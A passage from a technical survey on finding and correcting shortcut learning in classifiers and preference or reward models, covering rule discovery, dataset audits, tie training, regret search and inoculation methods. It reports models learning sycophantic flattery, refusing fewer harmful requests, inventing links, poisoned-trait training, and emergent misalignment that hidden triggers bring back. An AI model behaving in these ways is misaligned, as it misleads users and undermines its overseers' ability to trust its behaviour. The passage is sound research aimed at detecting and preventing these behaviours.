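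| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The editing step matters because something other than a shortcut can cause the same mistakes. Before editing anything, the researchers checked whether each model gave the answer associated with the pattern too often on conflict examples, which contain the pattern but have a different label. All ten rules passed this check on both models, but four of them failed the editing test on RoBERTa.

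The last row of the table is less convincing because it leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. But removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the rules that passed. The difference is that this rule had only 27 edited examples, and the researchers calculate that this gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would take about 80 examples at the 5% significance level, or about 120 at the 1% level.

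### What the confirmed rules were good for

The researchers used HANS, a test set in which shared words often point to the wrong answer, to check whether the rules helped in training. They trained the main model alongside a simple model given only the rules' outputs, with extra weight on rare groups. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last layer, lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%.

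On CivilComments, the order was reversed and DFR did best. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko's published figure for DFR with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic groups seem to have worked about as well as hand-labelled ones. The rules covered six of the dataset's eight identities and missed "male" and "female".

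The researchers also compared their rules with rules from simpler methods. With DFR on BERT, the single words most associated with a label gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical filter, and unfiltered suggestions from a language model gave 65.1%. The filter and the more complex rules therefore both helped with DFR, but with a different training method the single words did better than UNMASK's rules (69.3% to 66.0%).

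On film reviews, the editing test found no reliance. The statistical filter had selected words such as "superb" and "terrible", with odds ratios averaging about five. Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples to test, and removing the words changed the model's probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava say a working test should give this result, because sentiment words are part of the task and not a shortcut.

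But the test doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate features. On CivilComments, the largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. The models relied on insults but not on "superb", perhaps because a review usually contains other signs of the writer's opinion. Editing the input can't show whether a toxicity classifier should rely on insults, so its developers have to decide.

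### Preference data with no model to test

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three steps to RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark for reward models. They didn't test any reward models, so the results describe the benchmark's comparisons, not any model's behaviour.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the response | Side | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
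| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt concerns personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.6 |

The researchers describe several of these patterns as known reward-model biases. But the strongest may be the intended rule, since a model should often refuse to reveal personal information. The maths phrase looks more like a shortcut because it doesn't affect whether the solution is right. The odds ratios don't show this difference, so someone has to read the patterns to see it.

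None of the four methods in this section starts from an inferred split, but a developer could use them to describe one. In UNMASK's third step, membership of the smaller group would replace the label. In the earlier example with 3% of labels wrong, an agreement-only reward model produced an error set of 77 pairs. "The user is mistaken" is true of about 63% of those pairs and 0.2% of the others, so it would clearly distinguish the two groups. A property such as "the question is about history" would probably be about equally common in both.

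### Concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, audited a full-sized preference dataset before training on it. The dataset was Dolci, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. Their vocabulary came from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on an already fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They then took these steps:

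1. **Build concepts.** Group features that tend to appear together. This gave 814 concepts.
2. **Cluster the data.** For each preference pair, record how strongly each concept appears in the two responses combined, ignoring which one won. Group pairs with similar records. This gave 512 clusters with a median size of 401 pairs, after the researchers set aside about 13,000 of the 259,842 pairs because their responses activated few features.
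3. **Score the preference.** For pair i and concept m, let u(i, m) be the number of the concept's features found only in the preferred response, minus the number found only in the rejected one, divided by the number of features in the concept.
4. **Compare clusters.** For cluster k, calculate

   Δ(k, m) = average u(i, m) inside the cluster − average u(i, m) outside it.

5. **Check both halves.** Recalculate Δ separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset. Keep the result only if it has the same sign in both halves, and rank results by the smaller of the two effects.

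The second step has to ignore which response won, or the test would be circular. If the clusters depended on the winner, a difference between them in which kinds of response win would only reflect how the clusters were made. The splits by label that scored highly under EIIL's criterion had the same problem.

A second version of the method finds the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some concept, such as speculative physics, then tests which response concepts annotators or judges preferred more in those pairs than in the others.

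To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The first version predicted the changes in concepts well, with an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation. The prompt-based version had an R² of 0.58. Many of the prompt clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, probably too few to change the model much. Both R² values were measured on responses to prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

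Language models wrote descriptions of the clusters, and the researchers read examples to check them. They found the following problems:

| Pattern in the preferred responses | Change after DPO |
|---|---|
| They comply with unsafe requests | The model refused fewer harmful requests |
| They adopt the user's framing of speculative physics | The model praised users more on such prompts |
| They write fan fiction with questionable content | The model produced more of it |
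| They name the benchmark a question comes from | The model recognised benchmarks more often |
| They add links on sensitive topics | The model gave more links, almost all invented |

The researchers found few clearly sycophantic responses in Dolci outside the physics cluster, and DPO barely changed the model's already high scores on general sycophancy tests. A developer who measured only average sycophancy would probably have missed this cluster. The researchers also tried several ways to stop the model from learning these behaviours, with mixed success.

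### How the audit resembles an environment split

The audit produces a table with a row for each cluster and a column for each concept. Each row can serve as an environment. If a column's values change from row to row, that concept has an unstable relation to the label, and ZIN and EIIL search for this kind of instability.

Suppose the clusters recovered the two websites in the earlier example, with 500 preference pairs from each. If a concept counts as +1 when it favours the preferred response and −1 when it favours the rejected one, the table would be:

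| Cluster | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First site, where 5 users are mistaken | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Second site, where 45 users are mistaken | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.16 | 0 |

A developer could use these rows as environments in IRM or group DRO.

These environments are coarser than the ones an error set can give. Each of the 1,000 pairs has one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, so clusters that ignore which response won can't separate the 50 conflict pairs from the other 950, unless mistaken users also tend to ask about different subjects. The second step makes the statistical test fair but hides the most informative split.

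Subtracting the average outside each cluster also hides preferences that are uniform across the dataset. If annotators favoured agreement equally everywhere, Δ would be zero in every cluster, and agreement would never reach the top of the ranking. Bhalla and colleagues subtract this average because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so contain more of almost every feature, but a developer should look at the overall averages too.

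An unstable concept, one whose value varies between clusters, may also be part of the intended rule. Refusals should be preferred when a request is dangerous and rejected when it is harmless. After DPO on Dolci, the model refused fewer harmful requests, but it also improved by refusing fewer harmless ones. Treating refusal as a shortcut because it is unstable would penalise the distinction the developers want.

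### Describing the annotators or the reward model

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe what annotators prefer without starting from a list of suspected features. They convert both responses in each pair to numerical representations, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model names each of the autoencoder's features, and the researchers then select those that predict which response annotators preferred.

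They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, for example, the dataset could not reveal a preference for length. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal that predicts preferences. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, apparently an earlier version of the work, put the number at five to ten for each of six datasets. If real preference data depend on so few features, a person could read the whole list.

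One finding resembles the problem in Dolci. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals. A model trained on their votes might or might not learn this preference.

RewardExplainer, from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the reward model instead. For two responses to the same prompt, a language model suggests which feature made the reward model score one higher, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Another language model adds this feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring response's score falls. The researchers first trained the explaining model on GPT-4o's explanations, then used DPO to make it favour passing explanations over failing ones.

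The test used 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The table shows the share that passed in both directions with the best of three explaining models. The first method chose from a fixed list of attributes.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
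| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Even the best version failed more than half the time. The test is also lenient because it counts a change of any size in the right direction. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. Requiring a minimum effect size, like UNMASK's three points, would make a pass more meaningful.

Explanations that recur across many pairs are probably more reliable. He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six possible biases, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own context, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. These are easier to test than broad attributes such as "clarity" because an editor can add or remove them in a single sentence.

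| Method | Source of the descriptions | Check on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Rules proposed by a language model | Edits that remove a pattern |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Features inside the model before DPO | Behaviour before and after DPO |
| Movva and colleagues | Differences between response representations | Not part of the basic method |
| He and colleagues | A language model trained to explain scores | Edits that add and remove a feature |

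### Missing concepts

A method can find only the shortcuts it can express. UNMASK's rules must run as Python expressions, which excludes most features of meaning, topic and style. An expression can detect the phrase "you're right", but not agreement phrased in the user's own terms. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the filter. That could mean the data contain no shortcut, or that they contain one the rules couldn't express.

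A language model could judge properties that a program can't. Ravuru and Srivastava tested Qwen3-32B on simple patterns with known answers, and it was right 93.9% of the time. Suppose a judge with a 6% error rate searched the 1,000 pairs for those in which the user is mistaken. It would find 47 of the 50, but it would also mark 57 others, so more than half of the resulting group wouldn't belong there. Such judgements are accurate enough to describe a split, but not to use directly as groups for training.

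By contrast, sparse autoencoders can divide one concept into many narrow features, such as separate features for bold text in different formats. Grouping the features helps, but the groups may still not match the distinction a developer needs. For example, "agrees with a user who is wrong" combines a fact about the prompt with a fact about the response, so it may not appear as a single concept.

### Many comparisons

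Testing many combinations produces false discoveries. Testing UNMASK's 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, of which about 26 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The correction and the repeat test remove most of these. The Dolci audit compares up to 814 × 512 = 416,768 combinations. If none of the effects were real, about half would have the same sign in both halves of the data, and about one would be at least 4.7 standard errors from zero.

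Ranking by the smaller effect puts the most repeatable results first, so a developer who reads only the top of the list is less likely to run into this problem. But odd and even rows may contain near-copies of the same conversation, so splitting the data by source would be a stricter check.

A pattern can also be statistically sound but useless. For example, a pattern involving the Harry Potter houses passed both of UNMASK's tests, although it reflects the subject of a few questions rather than a general preference.

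### Edits that change too much

A counterfactual edit shows reliance on a feature only if nothing else that matters has changed. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so each measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern. On CivilComments, removing interjections together with the other patterns in a comment lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. Removing only the interjections had no statistically significant effect.

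An example from He and colleagues shows how an edit can mislead. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response is muddled about whether they can. To test the explanation that the reward model favours direct answers, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which raised the score from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also made the response clearer and more accurate, so the increase doesn't show that the reward model favours directness itself. Language model judges rated edits of this kind above 9 out of 10 on average.

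Rewriting can also make unintended changes to a response's style. RATE, a method by Reber and colleagues, corrects for this by rewriting twice. The editor removes a feature, then puts it back, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions. Because both have been through the editor, the unintended changes should largely cancel out. When the feature is agreement with the user, editing the opinion in the prompt and leaving the responses untouched is better still.

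### A checklist for accepting a split

A developer could use a split for training if it passes every check below. The numbers are rules of thumb, and no study has tested the list as a whole.

1. **The description fits new examples.** Write it after reading half of the smaller group, then check it on the other half. If possible, take the two halves from different sources.
2. **Other people can apply it.** Give two people the description and 100 unseen pairs in random order. They should agree on nearly all of them.
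3. **It says more than how the split was made.** "The reference model gets these pairs wrong" is true of any error set. "The user is mistaken" is a separate fact about the pairs.
4. **The labels are right.** Someone who can check the facts should confirm most of the labels in the smaller group.
5. **The feature is unwanted.** Decide this before looking at any training results, and decide separately for each kind of prompt. If the model should use the feature on some prompts, a single penalty across the whole dataset would be wrong.
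6. **The evidence allows for the search.** Count every description considered, correct for that number, and confirm the chosen one on data that played no part in the search.
7. **The model relies on the feature.** Edit at least 100 examples, adding the feature to some and removing it from others, and make neutral rewrites for comparison. The feature edits should change the scores by clearly more than the neutral ones. Use the model that will be trained, since BERT and RoBERTa gave different results on the same edits. If the model doesn't rely on the feature, keep the conflict examples for testing and train in the ordinary way.

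## Changing the data when a shortcut is suspected

Reweighting and group DRO can only use the conflict examples that a dataset already contains. There may be too few to teach the intended rule, or mislabelled examples may outnumber them. Some datasets, like the maths questions whose answer was always A, have none. In these cases, a developer has to add or alter data so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

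The most direct way to change the data is to write new conflict examples. In one version of the preference example, the model's reading of accuracy was wrong on a random 20% of the 1,000 pairs, and ordinary training gave agreement a score of 2.9 and accuracy a score of 1.4. Adding 900 correctly labelled conflict pairs would bring agreement to zero and leave accuracy at 1.4. Adding 2,000 instead would bring agreement to −0.8, and the model would start to favour contradicting users. The developer also has to know what the shortcut is and which response is right in every new pair.

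### How ties work

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties instead. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in shortcut features, with one randomly marked as preferred. For example, a user might ask which instrument to learn and say that the piano seems best. One response recommends the piano and the other the guitar, with equally sound advice. Training mixes these ties with the ordinary preference pairs and uses the same loss.

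If m is the margin between the two responses, the expected loss on a tie is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

which is lowest when m is zero. The responses are equally good, so features that track quality contribute nothing to the margin. Training can shrink it only by giving less weight to features that differ, such as agreement. The labels have to be random, because always preferring the guitar response would teach the model to disagree.

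The table shows the scores that minimise the exact loss when a developer adds ties to the 1,000 pairs with the noisy accuracy reading, assuming the model detects no difference in accuracy between tied responses.

| Ties added | Score for agreement | Score for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

With 1,000 ties, accuracy outweighs agreement. Adding more ties moves agreement's score closer to zero but never below it, whereas adding too many new conflict pairs can make it negative. Ties don't directly change accuracy's score, but it still shifts because the model refits it as agreement weakens.

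Ties also help when there are no conflict examples. If the accurate response agreed with the user in all 1,000 pairs, the best score for agreement would have no upper limit. Adding 1,000 ties would bring it down to 0.9, just below the score of 1.0 for accuracy.

For small score differences, and under a further stability condition, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the weight on shortcut features. In the simplest case, where all the shortcut features vary equally and independently,

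new shortcut weight / old shortcut weight ≤ αV / [αV + (1 − α)Vₜ].

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. V and Vₜ measure how much the shortcut features differ between the two responses in ordinary pairs and in ties. If ties make up 30% of the data, the weight falls to at most 70% of its old value when Vₜ equals V, and to at most 32% when Vₜ is five times V. Ties therefore reduce the weight more when their two responses differ more in the shortcut features.

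### Results on a small network and Llama-3.2-1B

When ties made up a quarter of the training data, Moya and colleagues' small neural network ranked about 70% of pairs correctly under a reversed correlation, up from about 25%, and its accuracy under the original correlation stayed the same. The benefit was hard to see on small training sets, where ordinary estimation error was the larger problem, so a developer with only 1,000 pairs might see little improvement at first.

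The researchers also added ties to the hotel comparisons they had used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The two hotels in a tie were nearly equal in quality, and in high-contrast ties they differed as much as possible in the irrelevant facts.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
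| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models with ties trained on more examples in total, but both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point gap between those models in the last column. Unexpectedly, the model with high-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. If it had only relied less on the irrelevant facts, its score without a correlation should have fallen between the other two, so the tests may also differ in difficulty.

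### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie does nothing if the model already scores its two responses equally. In an October 2026 follow-up, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out which ties in a pool would help most. They measure reliance on shortcuts by E, the average squared contribution of the shortcut features to the model's margins. For a linear model, adding tie j lowers E by approximately its influence,

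Aⱼ = (β/2N) tanh(mⱼ/2) ⟨∇E, K⁻¹dⱼ⟩,

where N is the number of ordinary pairs, mⱼ is the model's margin on the tie and dⱼ is the difference in shortcut features. K describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the shortcut weights. The tanh term gives the strength of the tie's push, and the last term shows whether the push reduces the model's current reliance. It can point the wrong way, in which case the tie makes the model rely on shortcuts more.

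Calculating influence takes a gradient for every tie, an estimate of K and a way to measure the shortcut. The margin takes only a run of the model and the starting model on both responses. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs, the expected influence of a tie with margin mⱼ is

E[Aⱼ | mⱼ] = (κ/N) mⱼ tanh(mⱼ/2),

where κ is the same positive number for every tie. A tie with a margin of 3 is then worth about 22 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Among methods that use only margins, the best is to take the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

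In the linear experiments, predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. The table compares accuracy under a reversed correlation for selection by margin and random selection.

| Model and task | Ties selected by margin | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

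In the emoji task, the safer response was always preferred and usually had more emojis. With 500 ties, selecting by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for selecting at random. On emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively. Selecting by margin did as well as selecting by influence on hotels and better on emojis.

The method cuts the number of ties needed for training by one-third to two-thirds, but the developer still has to build the whole pool before ranking it. Selection by margin could also favour faulty ties. If an edit accidentally makes one response worse, a model that scores quality accurately will give that pair a large margin, and training on the pair with random labels would weaken the intended rule. The experiments limited this risk by replacing hotel fields or deleting emojis, but a developer who rewrites prose should read the selected ties before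 using them.

### What a developer must know to build a tie

A developer doesn't always have to know the shortcut, but does have to know when two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues describe three ways to build ties:

- If the shortcut is known, edit that feature directly.
- If there are several suspects, such as length, tone and formatting, rewrite responses along each of them without changing the content.
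- If nobody has a suspect, combine responses across prompts. Two answers written for other prompts may be equally useless for this one but differ in many features.

Ties are only as reliable as people's judgement that two responses are equally good. If the people who approve ties like agreement enough to overlook small mistakes in agreeable responses, some of their ties will pair an agreeable response with a less agreeable but slightly more accurate one. Training on these ties will teach the model to trade a little accuracy for agreement.

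Each pair in a discovered split has a better and a worse response, so the split contains no ties. But its description can show which feature to edit. If the smaller group contains mistaken users, the developer knows to vary whether responses agree with the user while keeping their accuracy fixed.

If nobody can describe the split, the developer could still use its prompts. The model would write several responses to each prompt in the smaller group, and fact-checkers would grade them. Pairs of responses with equal grades would become candidate ties, and those with the largest reference-model margins would differ most in whatever the reference model relies on. No study has tested this method.

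### Counterfactual and neutral pairs

When a shortcut depends on the prompt, a single edit to the prompt can turn an ordinary pair into a conflict pair. A developer could copy each of the 1,000 pairs, reverse the user's opinion and leave both responses and the label unchanged. Agreement would then favour the preferred response in exactly half of the 2,000 pairs, so its best score would be zero. This takes far less work than writing new pairs, but it fails for responses that mention the user's opinion, since "You're right that the bridge opened in 1932" makes no sense after the user has named another year.

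Sometimes the feature is in the response instead. Kim, Oh and Lee proposed counterfactual pairs in 2025 to reduce bias towards long responses. RRM, a 2025 method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, is for reward models and doesn't start from a named feature. It adds neutral pairs in which neither response should win. Moya and colleagues say that RRM gives these pairs soft labels, whereas tie training picks a winner at random. A soft label of one-half has the same expected loss as a random winner, so the average gradient is the same. Random labels are more practical because they work with unmodified DPO code.

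The choice of pairs probably matters more than the form of the label. Two irrelevant answers may differ in length, vocabulary and subject but agree with the user to the same degree, so adding many such pairs would do little to reduce reliance on agreement. According to Moya, Matlia and colleagues, RRM and the length-bias method both keep many added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

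### Searching for situations where the goals differ

In reinforcement learning, a program can search for the missing conflict examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train an agent against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible reward on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

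Here V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π on that level. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the lowest maximum regret. Regret is a better target for the adversary than low reward because an impossible level gives every policy low reward but no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by picking it.

An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret on levels where the goals differ, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is on.

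The agent still needs access to levels where the goals differ, and the reward on those levels must be reliable. A reliable reward would be hard to get in preference training. Annotators who like agreement would reward the wrong response when the user is mistaken, and the search would then collect more of the annotators' mistakes.

The experiments used three maze games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The researchers compared training on randomly sampled levels with two regret-based methods. One replays the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other, called ACCEL, also edits them to make new ones.

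In two of the games, random sampling led to goal misgeneralization unless the goals differed in about 10% of the levels, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. All the regret-based versions worked at 1% in the corner game. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it did well in all three games even when the goals differed in only 0.001% of the sampled levels.

Exact regret is rarely available, so a practical version estimates the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has earned. This failed in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys and opens chests. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels where the goals differed, so the estimated regret on those levels was small, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

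The regret-based methods also can't replay a kind of level that never appears. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a level where the goals coincide into one where they differ. With edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the goals coincided in all the original levels. For language models, the equivalent would be a program that edits prompts to make the user mistaken, along with a grader that is given the right answer.

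### Filtering, inoculation, steering and reward shaping

A developer may instead keep most of the data and change what the model learns from it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to do this:

| Remedy | Change during training | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove examples or words that show the unwanted trait, or give them less weight | A detector for the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the trait, and drop it after training | A prompt that brings out the trait |
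| Activation steering | Push the model's activations towards the trait, and stop after training | A direction for the trait |
| Reward shaping | Replace the reward r with r − λs, where s scores the trait | A score and a strength λ |

Inoculation uses an instruction to produce the trait during training, and steering uses an added activation. If either already makes the model cheerful, learning to be cheerful reduces the training loss less. Reward shaping changes the reward so that it no longer favors the trait.

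Filtering can go too far. A filter that dropped every pair where agreement could explain the preference would remove 950 of the 1,000 pairs. The remaining 50 would fit "prefer disagreement" perfectly.

To test the remedies, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned the data for Llama-3.1-8B. In the supervised data, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to show a trait. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they created new pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins.

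This was enough to teach all five traits. After poisoning, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts. All four remedies could reduce the traits, but filtering individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which no particular word identifies. The researchers chose the traits themselves and built a direction for each from separate examples, so the test shows how well the remedies work once a developer has identified the problem.

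They did less well on problems already present in Dolci, the preference dataset the researchers audited. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently got models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests again without making them refuse harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

Steering towards refusal while training on the preferred responses made the steering direction less effective, as if training had counteracted it. Applying the steering to the rejected responses, many of which were refusals, worked better.

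The researchers reported the best remedy for each of four problems: flattery about speculative physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmarks and inventing links. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference data may have failed because the earlier supervised data contained much more of it. A developer who repairs only the final dataset can therefore miss an earlier source of the same behaviour.

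Remedies that targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often had the side effect of reducing other kinds, such as tables and emojis. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting overall.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation can work even when every example fits both rules. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote answers to maths questions, putting all of them in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English if that instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. No split of the data could have separated the two habits, because they appeared together in every example.

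Another model was trained on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with the Spanish instruction added only to the Spanish half. The model then answered in French. Adding the instruction to only some examples requires a split, so a developer could use a discovered group to choose those examples.

The same approach reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers to a narrow task causes misbehaviour elsewhere. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misbehaviour on three datasets, including one of insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. The instruction had to describe the behaviour, as a similar one that mentioned writing code but not the errors didn't help.

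A model inoculated on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a test prompt told it that it wrote insecure code. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that even prompts with the opposite meaning to the training instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could trigger misbehaviour. Other triggers shared only the instruction's sentence structure or a few of its words. Dubiński and colleagues had reported similar triggers earlier in 2026. The model may learn to misbehave under prompts that resemble the training instruction, in which case testing it with an ordinary prompt makes inoculation look more complete than it is.

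Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They first train the adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. In the preference example with the noisy accuracy reading, a frozen adapter that scored agreement at 2.9 would leave the second adapter nothing to learn about agreement, so the second would learn only accuracy, with a score of 1.4.

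This suggests that a discovered split could be useful even if nobody can describe it, because a reference model that has learned only the shortcut could serve as the frozen adapter. Riché and colleagues didn't try this.

Nine experiments on models from five families compared inoculation adapters with inoculation prompting, steering and two other methods. On average, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the desired one than inoculation prompting did. Two versions that let training adjust the adapter's strength kept more of the desired trait. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

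The adapters had a clearer advantage when no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait. In one experiment, the model learned to answer in French from text written in a cipher it couldn't use beforehand. Inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher, but the adapters mostly did.

In three experiments on leftover triggers, the researchers found none created by the basic adapter, and an automated search for harmful prompts found no new ones either. The adjustable versions left some triggers, but these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. A developer who uses either method should test the model with prompts that negate, imitate and partly repeat any instruction used in training.

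### Matching the remedy to the situation

The table gives a remedy for each situation. The experiments above, mostly on artificial data, support the remedies for named shortcuts, but nobody has tested the remedies for a split without a description. The handwritten conflict pairs in the last column should not be used in training.

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
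| A named shortcut that an editor can change | Counterfactual pairs, or ties that differ in that feature | Editing responses or prompts, and checking that their quality hasn't changed | Editing the feature still changes the model's scores, or accuracy falls on ordinary pairs |
| A named trait spread throughout the responses | Reward shaping or an inoculation adapter | A trait score, or a separate dataset and training run | The trait returns under unusual prompts, or other traits change too |
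| A split that nobody can describe | Ties made from equally graded responses to its prompts | Several graded responses per prompt | Readers find that the ties with the largest margins aren't equal, or a new reference model makes the same mistakes |
| No conflict examples, but a program can generate situations | A search for high regret | A generator, a reliable reward and an estimate of the best possible result | The search finds no situations where the goals differ, or the reward there favours the wrong goal |
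| No conflict examples, and an unwanted trait in every response | Inoculation prompting if a prompt brings out the trait, otherwise an inoculation adapter | A description or examples of the trait | Prompts that resemble the training instruction bring the trait back |
| No conflict examples and no suspected shortcut | Ties that differ in as many ways as possible | Many equal pairs, some of which may do nothing | Ordinary tests look normal, and the model fails on handwritten conflict pairs or only after release |
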